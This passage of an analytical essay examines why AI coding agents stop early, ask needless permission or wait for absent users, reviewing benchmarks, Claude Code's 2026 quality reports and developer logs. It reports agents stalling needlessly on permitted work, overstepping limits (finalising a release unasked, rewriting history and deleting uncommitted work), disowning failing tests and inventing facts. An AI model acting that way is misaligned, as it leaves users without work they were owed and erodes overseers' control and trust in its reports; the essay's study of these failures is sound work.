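Suppose that following up takes the user two minutes, including the time it takes to notice that nothing happened. If undoing the rename takes one minute, the threshold is 1/(1+2), or one third. The agent should make the edit if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the user wanted it, even if they probably wanted only an opinion. If the action would take an hour to undo, the threshold rises to 60/62, or about 0.97, and the agent should answer without acting unless it is nearly certain that the user wanted the action.

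At $p = 0.6$, making the small edit wastes an expected 0.4 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for only answering. If the action takes an hour to undo, acting wastes an expected 24 minutes, while only answering still wastes 1.2, even though the user's wording may be the same. The main weakness of the GPT-5.1 instruction is that it makes the decision depend on the form of the question and the model's answer, but not on how long the action would take to undo. It therefore works well for "should we rename this function?" but badly for "should we move billing to a new database?"

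The cost of a follow-up also varies. If the user has gone home for the night, an agent that stops after saying "yes" may waste eight hours. Counting all of that as lost time gives these thresholds:

| Action | User | $d$ (minutes) | $u$ (minutes) | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Present | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Large change | Present | 2 | 60 | 0.97 |
| Small edit | Away overnight | 480 | 1 | 0.002 |
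| Large change | Away overnight | 480 | 60 | 0.11 |

A false statement that the user is away can do harm. With these illustrative numbers, it lowers the threshold for the large change from 0.97 to 0.11, so an agent that followed the rule would act on a mere suspicion that the user wanted it to, even though the user is there and could have answered in two minutes.

Tang and colleagues' findings suggest that an agent's mistakes are usually easy to undo. Across all kinds of misalignment, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of episodes, and another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. When overreach had a visible resolution, developers fixed the problem themselves in 13.33% of cases, more often than with any other kind of misalignment. Tang and colleagues think this is because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back. These figures are a reason to act on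 small requests, but the severity ratings are the least reliable part of the study, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time.

### What the rule leaves out

The agent has to estimate $p$ and may do it badly. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents that misread a developer's intent had usually chosen a plausible reading of an underspecified request. One agent, for instance, took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. If an agent overlooks the other possible meanings, it will overestimate $p$ and act too often. These errors matter most when $u$ is large, because even a small overestimate can then do a lot of harm.

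The rule also depends on the user noticing an unwanted action at once. An edit that goes unnoticed for a month may take far more than a minute to undo, because other code may depend on it by then. An agent that acts on an uncertain reading should therefore state what it changed and what it took the question to mean. This helps the user catch an unwanted edit early, which keeps $u$ close to the agent's estimate.

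A middle option between acting and only answering is for the agent to say yes, give its reasons and prepare the rename as a proposed change that the user can accept with a click. Rejecting the proposal takes almost no effort, and accepting it saves most of the follow-up. Cursor's fix for GPT-5's needless questions relied on such proposals. They work less well for actions with immediate effects, such as restarting a server.

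Some harm can't be undone. If an agent publishes a password, the loss can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and as $u$ grows without limit the threshold approaches 1. The agent should then ask, however the user phrased the message. Anthropic offers a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 that encourages it to edit files and run tests freely, but to ask before deleting branches, dropping database tables, overwriting shared history or posting messages that others can see. Anthropic warns that without such guidance, the model might do these things unasked.

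The rule doesn't account for authority, because $p$ measures only what the user wants. A developer may want an agent to release a new version but have no right to approve the release. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

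For payments, Anthropic recommends a prompt that tells Claude never to send money itself, even when a person says they have checked and approved the transfer. Claude prepares the request, and a person releases the payment. The user has stated plainly what they want, so $p$ is 1, but that isn't enough for Claude to send the money. Anthropic adds that the prompt guides Claude but can't enforce the rule, so developers should also have a person approve each call to any tool that can move money.

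## GPT-5 on NL2Repo-Bench: waiting for a user who is not there

OpenAI warns in its guides that its models may stop too soon, but doesn't say how often they do. Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) give figures in *NL2Repo-Bench* for GPT-5 and other models of that year, working when nobody was available to reply. GPT-5 ended 84.5% of its runs without declaring the job finished. They conclude that it is better suited to working with a person than alone. But the 84.5% may include runs in which GPT-5 wasn't waiting for a reply, and they didn't test how it does with a person present.

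### Rebuilding a library from one document

In each of the benchmark's 104 tasks, the agent must rebuild an existing open-source Python library. It starts in a folder that contains only a specification, which averages about 18,800 tokens and describes what the library does, which other packages it needs, how its files are laid out and how its functions behave. The agent sees neither the original code nor the tests. It gets one opening instruction, then works alone with no limit on the number of steps. When the run ends, the researchers run the original library's tests on the new code. The score is the share of tests that pass, averaged over all the tasks.

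The original libraries range from 300 to 120,000 lines of code. A quarter of the tasks involve libraries of at most 1,500 lines, and almost a third involve ones with 4,000 or more.

Most of the models, including GPT-5, ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives the model a `finish` tool for declaring the task complete. If the model instead stops to ask the user something, the session waits for a reply. No reply comes in the benchmark, so the run ends and the tests run on whatever is in the folder.

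### What the two measures count

Ding, Long and colleagues use two measures to sort incomplete runs. The early-stop rate is the share of tasks in which the agent calls `finish` within 100 steps. The non-finish rate is the share in which it never calls `finish`, either because it halts to wait for the user or because it times out. In the remaining runs, the agent calls `finish` after more than 100 steps.

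| Model | Early stop | Non-finish | `finish` called later | Average steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 180.7 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 4.8% | 70.2 | 13.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest score in OpenHands, averaged 181.6 steps and a score of 39.9%. GPT-5 took fewer than half as many steps and scored a little over half as much. A step here is smaller than a tool call. GPT-5 made only 34.3 tool calls per task, so its 78.4 steps probably include tool results as well as the model's own outputs. On that basis, the 100-step cut-off equals about 45 tool calls.

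The early-stop rate is a rough stand-in for early finishes. A model that correctly rebuilds a 300-line library in 60 steps counts as stopping early, while one that declares a half-built library complete after 150 steps doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4 had no early stops, but that doesn't mean it reliably stopped only when the work was done. It called `finish` in 102 runs, and its code passed every test for only five of the 104 libraries, so at least 97 of the libraries it declared complete failed some of the original tests. Those may not all be early finishes, since some failures may reflect details that the tests required and the specification left unclear.

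### How many of GPT-5's runs were waiting

GPT-5's non-finish rate of 84.5%, or about 88 runs, is an upper limit on how often it waited for a user, because the rate also counts timeouts. Timeouts were probably rare, since GPT-5's longest run was 165 steps, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of 990. But GPT-5 may think for a long time before each step, so a run with few steps can still be slow.

The non-finish rate may also include runs in which GPT-5 wrote something like "The library is complete" as ordinary text but never called `finish`. Such a run would count as a non-finish, even though it was really an early finish or even a success.

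Ding, Long and colleagues base their interpretation on case studies as well as the rate. They give "I have set up the structure, should I proceed?" as an example of how GPT-5 halts. The request was unnecessary because the task was to build the whole library. They don't report how many of the 88 runs ended with a question like this, though reading the last message of each run would have shown it.

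The paper also contradicts itself in two places. One passage says GPT-5 halts and awaits confirmation in 13.4% of tasks, but by the paper's own definition that figure is the share of runs in which it called `finish` early. The text also describes GPT-5's average of 78.4 steps as the lowest of any model, although a table gives Qwen3-Thinking 70.2. The paper cites GPT-5's low step count as further evidence that it waits for people. But Qwen3-Thinking, with even fewer steps, declared the work complete in about half its runs, so short runs can come from overconfidence as well as from waiting.

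### Is GPT-5 better suited to working with people?

Some outside evidence supports this reading. Before GPT-5's release, Cursor also found that the model interrupted longer tasks to check with the user. OpenAI's guide for the model includes an instruction to keep working without asking such questions, which suggests that OpenAI had seen them too.

GPT-5 also achieved a lot with each tool call. It scored 21.7% with 34 calls per task, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 needed 126 to score 22.7%. Ding, Long and colleagues infer that GPT-5's individual steps were good but that it took too few of them. That is plausible, but short runs may look efficient with any model. The first files an agent writes may make many tests pass at once, while later steps address harder problems that affect only a few.

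If stopping was GPT-5's main problem, it should fall furthest behind on large libraries, where an early stop leaves the most work undone. The scores by library size fit this at first sight:

| Model | Up to 1,500 lines | 1,500–4,000 lines | 4,000 lines or more | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.4% | 181.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 275.1 |

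GPT-5 scored 69% as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the smallest libraries and only 45% as much on the largest. But Kimi K2's scores are almost the same as GPT-5's, even though Kimi K2 took three and a half times as many steps. A model that keeps working but struggles with larger projects can get the same scores as one that stops, so the scores aren't enough to tell which happened with GPT-5.

Qwen3-Thinking is another problem for the collaborative reading of GPT-5. It didn't call `finish` in 46.2% of its runs, yet Ding, Long and colleagues don't suggest that it is suited to working with people. They attribute its poor results to overconfidence, which explains only the runs in which it did call `finish`. If a high non-finish rate is evidence of a collaborative design in GPT-5, it should also be some evidence of one in Qwen3-Thinking.

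The experiment also had no human in it, so it can show that GPT-5 did badly alone, but not whether it would have done better with a person answering its questions. A fair test would give every model the same simulated user and measure whether GPT-5 improved more than the others.

NL2Repo-Bench also doesn't report a run with OpenAI's persistence instruction, which would have been a simple way to test how firmly fixed the habit was. It tests GPT-5 in only one harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score varied by about a point across three harnesses, but GPT-5 stops for a different reason, so this is weak evidence that its results would be as stable. The 84.5% is best read as describing GPT-5's behaviour with one prompt in OpenHands.

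### What "continue" might have recovered

*NL2Repo-Bench* does not report the obvious follow-up test, which is to run GPT-5 with a script that sends "continue" whenever the session is waiting. That test would help distinguish the tasks GPT-5 failed because it stalled from the tasks it was unable to do.

The paper includes two further experiments, both with results only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first capped the number of steps. The model's scores rose steadily as the cap went from 50 to 200, then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages about 182 steps without a cap, so cutting its runs to half that length lowers its score substantially.

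GPT-5 probably also lost points by stopping at 78 steps, but we can't tell how many from the experiment. It may get more done per step, in which case it had less left to do. A cap can also interrupt a model mid-edit and leave broken code, whereas GPT-5 stopped on its own and may have left its files in working order.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code and could see the tests while it worked. Its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Knowing exactly what the code had to do therefore added about 19 points to the score of a model that was already doing well. A message saying "continue" doesn't provide that knowledge. If prompting had raised GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in OpenHands, GPT-5 would have gained 18 points and still failed about 60% of the tests.

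### "Ready for your next instruction"

Agents doing scientific work also wait for absent users. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks based on published papers in fields such as biology, chemistry and geophysics. Each agent had to form a hypothesis, search for evidence, write and run code, analyse the results, write a report and review it, all without human help. Each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs.

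One of the agents, Alibaba's qwen3.7-max running in Claude Code, ended its turn on one task after four steps, or about 65 seconds. It had a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but had written no code. In its last message, it announced that it was stopping and ended with "Ready for your next instruction."

The agent stopped there even though the prompt required it to work through all six stages and write two named files before stopping. The task was feasible, since Claude Sonnet 5 completed it in the same harness by simulating 400 farmers over 12 seasons and writing a full paper. That paper had little scientific value because its main result followed directly from numbers the model had chosen itself.

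In another run, qwen3.7-max started a set of forecasting models in the background. It said it would check the results later instead of waiting for them, and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" The harness then killed the job, and the run produced nothing.

To find out how common such failures were, Fei and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine the records and files from every run and label what went wrong, using a list of 45 failure patterns. It found clear cases of "premature termination" in 129 of the 800 runs, or 16.1%, and less certain cases in another 108. The clear cases were unevenly spread:

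| Model | Harness | Clear cases in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |
| qwen3.7-max | Claude Code | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 13 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |

The 44 for GPT-5 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, may have different causes from GPT-5's behaviour on NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-5 mini was the only model that ran in Codex, so the harness may be partly responsible. A small model also runs into more errors that it can't fix, and Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up "at the first sign of execution friction". An agent that quits after an error message fits that definition even if it didn't stall.

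Some stalls may be missing from the 129 as well. Fei and colleagues use the forecasting run as an example of a different pattern, failure to interact properly with the environment, and classify a Claude Sonnet 5 run under a third, failure to deliver. In the Sonnet run, the agent started training a model and ended its turn, expecting a scheduling tool to wake it later, but the session closed first. All three agents handed back control before the work was done, and the study has no single category for that.

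The labels are fairly reliable overall. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, agreement between the experts and the automated judge was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for the group of patterns that includes premature termination, because those labels depend on judging the agent's reasoning. They also acknowledge that limits on time and tokens may have led some agents to stop early.

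Stopping early was far from the most common failure. In 660 runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during the review stage and delivered the work without fixing it, which is closer to finishing early than to stalling. One agent called its main finding "uninterpretable" in the review section of its report but still put it at the start of the abstract.

### Building whole projects in 2026

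In the original NL2Repo-Bench results, GPT-5 completed only one library, and no model completed more than five. The average share of tests passed can rise without any library being completed. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a system that divides planning and coding among several agents. The system passed 48.24% of the tests on average, more than any single agent in the original paper, but neither it nor the methods compared with it completed a library in 520 attempts.

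Stopping early may no longer be what holds the best models back. *E2E-SWE*, a Meta paper by Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), points out that a library's own tests can reject correct code, because developers write them to maintain one codebase and they may depend on its internal structure. The paper's benchmark, also called E2E-SWE, uses new tests that are matched to the specification and check only behaviour a user can observe. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, and the typical original project has about 7,400 lines, well into the range that NL2Repo-Bench classes as hard. Claude Opus 5 completed 67.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%.

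A model that often stalled couldn't build so many large projects without help. But the tasks, tests and harness differ from NL2Repo-Bench's, so these results don't show how the same models would score there.

The E2E-SWE results also weaken the idea that a short run means the model gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 67.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 219.6 but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. Reasoning effort made a clearer difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both completed more projects at each higher setting from "low" to "xhigh", though Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve further at "max". This fits the suggestion that low effort makes a model hand work back sooner, but better planning at higher settings would produce the same result.

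Ding, Bi and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which tends to ask more questions. Astra could be much better than GPT-5 at building a library and still stop halfway to ask whether to continue.

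## Claude Code in early 2026: stopping early and asking permission

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public bug tracker. She reported that the agent had been unusable for complex engineering since February. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* quotes her as writing that "every senior engineer on my team" had similar experiences. Many users had already complained, but her report included statistics from thousands of sessions, among them a count of how often Claude had tried to stop early or ask permission to continue. Three weeks later, Anthropic confirmed that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse. Those changes explain some of the complaints but don't explain the stopping very well, and the count of stops is less reliable than it looks.

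### One developer's logs

Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer. The developer Ben Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse his records and posted the result as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Laurenzo's issue uses the same analysis, which covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between January 30 and April 1. Press reports usually credited the data to Laurenzo, but Vanik describes the logs as his own, so the figures probably come from one developer's work rather than a team's.

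The analysis attributes this behavior to a lack of thinking. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the theory is that when it reasons only briefly, it does whatever takes the least effort, such as editing a file without reading it, choosing the simplest fix, asking permission or stopping. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Claude had no special knowledge of the cause. In a closing note to the analysis, it writes that it can't tell "from the inside" whether it is thinking deeply.

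### The script that caught "should I continue?"

Vanik had written a stop hook to keep Claude working. Whenever Claude tried to end its turn, the script searched Claude's last message for phrases like "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent a correction such as "Do not ask. Continue working until the task is complete." According to the analysis, the script fired 173 times in 17 days from March 8, and never before that date.

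| Category | Firings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership-dodging | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Session length | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

These categories add up to 149, not 173, and a day-by-day list in the same analysis adds up to 176. The analysis doesn't explain the differences. Of the 149 firings, 62 concern stopping or asking, counting permission-seeking, premature stopping and session length. Even if all 24 missing firings belonged to those three categories, they would make up about half of the 173.

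Most of the other phrases involve Claude denying responsibility for a problem, typically a failing test. That is also a bad way to end a turn, but a message containing one of these phrases can still be true. One user in the Hacker News discussion of the issue said Claude had correctly identified some faults in his projects as pre-existing. But Vanik's script tells Claude that every test passed before it started, so it must have caused any failure. When several agents work at once, another agent could also have caused the failure.

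The script can overcount or undercount. It matches words without checking whether the task is complete, so "I fixed the existing bug" would trigger it. To avoid an endless loop, it fires at most once in a row, so if Claude receives a correction and then asks again, the script lets it stop and doesn't count the second request. It also searches for ownership phrases first and reports only the first match, so a message that disowns a failed test and then asks "should I continue?" counts only as ownership-dodging. The true number of permission requests may therefore be higher than 40.

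### Why "none before March 8" means little

The contrast between 173 firings and none may only reflect when Vanik installed the script. The analysis takes its counts from the script's own log, gives no installation date, and describes the script as something he hadn't needed while Claude was working well. The contrast would be strong evidence if the script had been running since January, or if Vanik had searched his older logs for the same phrases, but the analysis doesn't report either.

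Claude was almost certainly doing some of this earlier. Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the incidents behind the script's original phrases must have come before it first fired. According to the analysis, Vanik also had to correct Claude for dodging responsibility six times before March 8 and 13 times afterwards, so Claude already had the habit before the increase. Searching the February logs for all the phrases would have been a much better comparison. Vanik later urged other users to look for similar signs in their own logs, but by his account Claude Code deletes them after 20 days unless the user changes a setting, so few people still had February's.

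The increase in workload makes the raw count harder to interpret. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. Even if each agent stopped only as often as before, the total would have risen several times over. The firings were also very uneven, with none from March 9 to 13 and 96 of the 176 in the daily list on three days (March 18, 21 and 24). Differences in how much work Vanik gave his agents, or in how many phrases were in the script by then, could more easily produce that pattern than a change in the model.

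The analysis also claims that sessions which used to run for 30 minutes "now stalled every 1-2 minutes". The script's log doesn't support this. A single session that stalled every two minutes would stall 240 times in an eight-hour day, but the script fired only 43 times across all sessions on its busiest day. The script may have missed most of the stalls, the analysis may exaggerate, or it may use "stalled" for any mistake that needed a person's attention.

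### Fewer reads and more interrupts

The other measurements don't depend on when Vanik installed his script, because Claude computed them from the session records.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
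| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The fall in reads per edit is the best evidence that something changed. An agent that doesn't read a file before editing it can easily break the code around the edit, and Vanik saw Claude insert new code between a comment and the function it described. But more than four fifths of the fall happened before March 8. The ratio dropped from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week.

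The "good" period is also a small baseline. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its edits, so it had only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and 23. The same arithmetic gives about 16,000 tool calls and only about 15 interrupts. Vanik remembers January as the month when Claude worked as he expected, but Claude had deleted most of that month's logs.

His way of working may account for part of the change in reading. In March, 26% of his requests to Anthropic's servers came from subagents, helper agents Claude starts for jobs such as research and code review. If a subagent reads the files and its parent makes the edits, the parent's ratio of reads to edits falls even though the total amount of reading hasn't. The analysis doesn't explain how it treated such cases.

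Interrupts are weak evidence of stalling, because a user can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped. An interrupt means that the user pressed Escape while Claude was working, usually because it was doing the wrong thing. The interrupt rate is a rough measure of how much supervision Vanik's agents needed, but it also depends on how closely he watched them. After March 8 he stopped running many agents at once and went back to supervising single sessions. It is easier to catch an agent's mistakes when watching only one, so the rate would probably have risen even if Claude had made no more mistakes than before.

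The most dramatic figure in the analysis is an 80-fold rise in requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The analysis attributes this partly to Claude wasting effort on failed attempts. But Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally causes at least one request, so the February logs must be incomplete. The analysis reports a gap of this kind only for January.

### Cherny's reply and the fall in thinking

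Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to the analysis on April 6. Its main suspected cause was a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing users Claude's thinking, because the problems coincided with that change. Cherny said that the change affected only the display and that Claude was still thinking. However, the text of that thinking no longer appeared in the logs on the user's machine, which he thought had misled Claude when it analysed them.

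However, the analysis had allowed for missing text. Each block of thinking carries a signature, a string of characters whose length closely follows the length of the thinking (a correlation of 0.971 over 7,146 blocks), so Claude could estimate the amount of thinking even when the text was hidden.

| Period | Estimated thinking per block (median, in characters) |
|---|---|
| January 30 – February 8 | 2,200 |
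| Late February | 720 |
| March 1 – 5 | 560 |
| From March 12, all thinking hidden | 600 |

These estimates support Cherny on the point in dispute. The length of thinking had already fallen by about three quarters before Anthropic hid it, and was the same afterward as in the days before, so hiding it can't have caused the fall.

Cherny offered another explanation for February. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. That date closely matches the fall in the estimates. However, the analysis overlooks that Vanik's earliest sessions predate the launch and must have used an older model. The baseline therefore differs from the later periods in its model as well as in its thinking, and a new model that thinks more briefly doesn't necessarily think worse.

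The estimates also raise a problem for the theory that short thinking made Claude stop. Thinking was about as short in late February as in March. If short thinking was the cause, Claude should have been asking "should I continue?" in late February too. Perhaps it was, but no script was counting the questions then. Otherwise, something else must have changed in March.

Vanik suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link between the changes and a shortage of computing power. The evidence for rationing in the analysis is that signature length varied with the time of day. Before Anthropic hid the thinking, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour as in the worst, and afterwards it was 8.8 times as long. But the 8.8 figure depends on an hour with only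 13 blocks of thinking. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again, so this evidence for rationing largely disappears.

### Anthropic's three causes

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes, all in the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less capable and much faster. On April 6, Cherny still called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored the high default the next day and now calls the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

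On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old thinking once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, Claude Code kept clearing it for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a tool call, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current task. It kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why". Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

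On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic doesn't say whether the drop was relative or in percentage points.

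Comparing the dates with Vanik's logs shows how much each change could explain:

| Change | In effect | What it could explain in Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking (not among Anthropic's three causes) | From February 9 | The February falls in thinking and in reads per edit |
| Medium effort by default | March 4 – April 7 | The stops from March 8, but only in sessions that used the default |
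| Loss of earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Part of the last rise in interrupts |
| Brevity instruction | April 16 – 20 | Nothing, because the logs end on April 1 |

Of the causes Anthropic gave, only the lower default effort covers the dates when the script fired. But Vanik wrote in the discussion after Cherny's reply that he had set Claude to maximum effort and turned adaptive thinking off. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo also replied that her team was already using maximum effort. The estimated length of Claude's thinking in Vanik's sessions hardly changed when the default did, which is consistent with this. If he used those settings throughout March, the lower default doesn't explain the stops in his sessions. He doesn't say when he turned adaptive thinking off, so adaptive thinking may still explain what happened in February.

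The bug that dropped Claude's earlier reasoning began the day after the last firing in the script's log, so it can't have caused any of those firings either. It could have made later stalls more harmful. Someone running ten sessions might not notice a stalled one for over an hour, and leaving a session idle that long triggered the bug. When they typed "continue", Claude would resume the job but keep losing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic links the bug to forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but doesn't mention stopping.

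Anthropic's account doesn't explain February's fall in thinking or most of the fall in reads per edit, and it doesn't mention adaptive thinking. InfoQ (2026) points out that it also omits the complaint that Claude Code hands more work to subagents running Haiku, a cheaper model.

The independent developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from Anthropic's post that "the models themselves were not to blame". That is right for the three causes Anthropic lists, but some users reported similar behaviour outside Claude Code. One commenter on Hacker News said Opus 4.6 had begun making excuses such as "this has taken too many turns" in GitHub's Copilot and other products. Another had used a different harness since December, with only one significant change to it, and still found Claude had become "unusable" over the past month. These are anecdotes,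 and other users in the same discussion had noticed no decline, but Anthropic's three causes can't explain problems in other companies' harnesses.

### Did lower reasoning effort make Claude stop?

Lower reasoning effort may explain the early stops, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic says that Claude's output is generally better when it thinks for longer, and OpenAI found that GPT-5 sometimes ended runs too early at its "minimal" setting. One Claude Code user said that he lost about a day's work before he learned of the lower default, and that he had no more terrible sessions after switching to maximum effort, but he was describing poor work in general rather than early stops.

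Other users had set Claude to high effort and still saw it stop early. One asked it to complete every item on a list and not to stop before the end, but it stopped after about 80% of them for no apparent reason. Another described a "rush to completion". Reasoning effort may well affect whether Claude stops early, but these reports suggest that raising it does not fully solve the problem.

However, a high effort setting doesn't guarantee much thinking at any particular step. A user sent Cherny the records of five bad sessions, and he confirmed that every request had used high effort. But with adaptive thinking, Claude had done no reasoning on the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The steps with deep reasoning were correct. Claude could plausibly also decide to stop on a step without reasoning, but Cherny's examples were about invented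 facts. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user soon reported that the results were still poor.

Vanik could use his logs to test more directly whether short thinking causes Claude to stop. The signatures show roughly how much Claude thought before each message. If short thinking causes stops, they should be shorter just before the messages in which Claude tried to stop than before those in which it carried on. The analysis compares only averages over whole periods, and too many other things changed between those periods. A controlled experiment that ran the same jobs at medium and high effort would be better still.

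Such a test would have to control for the prompt, which can also give Claude a reason to stop. After one user accidentally let Claude know his deadline, it began telling him that only a few days were left, that they should put some of the work aside, and that he should go to bed. Several users blamed the larger context window that Anthropic had recently introduced, which lets sessions run much longer before the harness summarises them. One found that Opus 4.6 worked well in Cursor with the old limit and noticeably worse with the new one. A longer transcript might make Claude more likely to propose a break, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

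### Later Claude models

Reports of Claude asking to stop continued after Anthropic had undone all three changes. According to the undated article *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit*, Opus 4.7 interrupts long coding jobs to ask "should we stop here?" It sometimes offers a list of choices that includes pausing and continuing later. The article suggests that Anthropic trained the model to confirm before taking significant actions and overdid it, but it gives no evidence for this and doesn't name any of the affected users. It proposes telling Claude at the start to finish the whole task without asking for confirmation, which reportedly reduces the interruptions but doesn't always work.

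A companion piece, *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report*, describes Opus 4.8 abandoning simple jobs such as formatting a document, with remarks like "we've done enough". Some of those cases involve a tool that lets Claude end a conversation. Using this tool at the wrong moment may be a different fault from stopping to ask a question, though both leave the user's job unfinished.

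Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is better at long tasks than its earlier models, and its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends keeping the model at "xhigh" effort, a level above high, and seeing how far it gets in one turn. Both accounts could be true, because a model can do more work per turn on average and still stop needlessly in some runs. The best figures on a later Claude model come from Fei and colleagues' study of research tasks, which found clear early stops in seven of Opus 4.8's 100 runs. They didn't test Opus 4.6, so their results can't show whether Claude has improved since the spring.

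Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations, and to introduce changes that might make Claude less capable more gradually. Its plans don't mention counting how often Claude stops or asks to continue. Vanik proposes tracking this count across all users as an early warning of the next decline. The idea is sound even though his own count is weak. Anthropic would need to keep the list of phrases it searches for fixed and divide the number of matches by the number of turns. Otherwise, a busy week or a longer list could be mistaken for a decline in the model.

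## Cursor and Devin: stops caused by the software around the model

Cursor and Devin each had a case in which the software around the model triggered the model's tendency to give up or rush. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs models from several companies in one harness, so a user whose agent keeps stopping can switch models and see whether the stops go away. Several users did this between August 2025 and July 2026, and the stops often did go away, which suggests that the model was a cause. Cursor's engineers also found that one of their own instructions had made an OpenAI model give up. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop rushing by giving it a larger context window but letting it use only part of it.

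### Typing "continue" in Cursor

Most of the complaints come from Cursor's public forum. People post there when something breaks, so the threads show that the fault exists but not how often it happens.

The August 2025 thread *GPT5 bug after several requests stops working properly* reports that GPT-5 worked well in a new chat until the context window was about half full. After that, it would announce a change, edit one line or nothing, and end its turn. When the user told it to keep going, it did one more thing and stopped again. Asked to run a simple test ten times, GPT-5 ran it once, while Claude and xAI's Grok completed all ten runs in Cursor. Cursor's staff asked for details, suggested an update the user had already installed and promised to investigate, but never gave a cause.

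GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for coding agents, brought similar complaints. The first user in *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops before what you give it is truly* had heard that the model worked nonstop until a job was done, but in Cursor it kept pausing for instructions during a simple code reorganisation. Another wrote that GPT-5 went from "0-100" where Codex stopped three times. Others said that plain GPT-5 stalled too, although one of them said they had reported this in the model's first weeks and may be the person who started the August thread. No staff member offered a cause here either. One user quoted OpenAI's warning that GPT-5-Codex is "not a drop-in replacement for GPT-5" because it needs significantly different prompting, and concluded that everyone had to wait for Cursor to rewrite its prompt.

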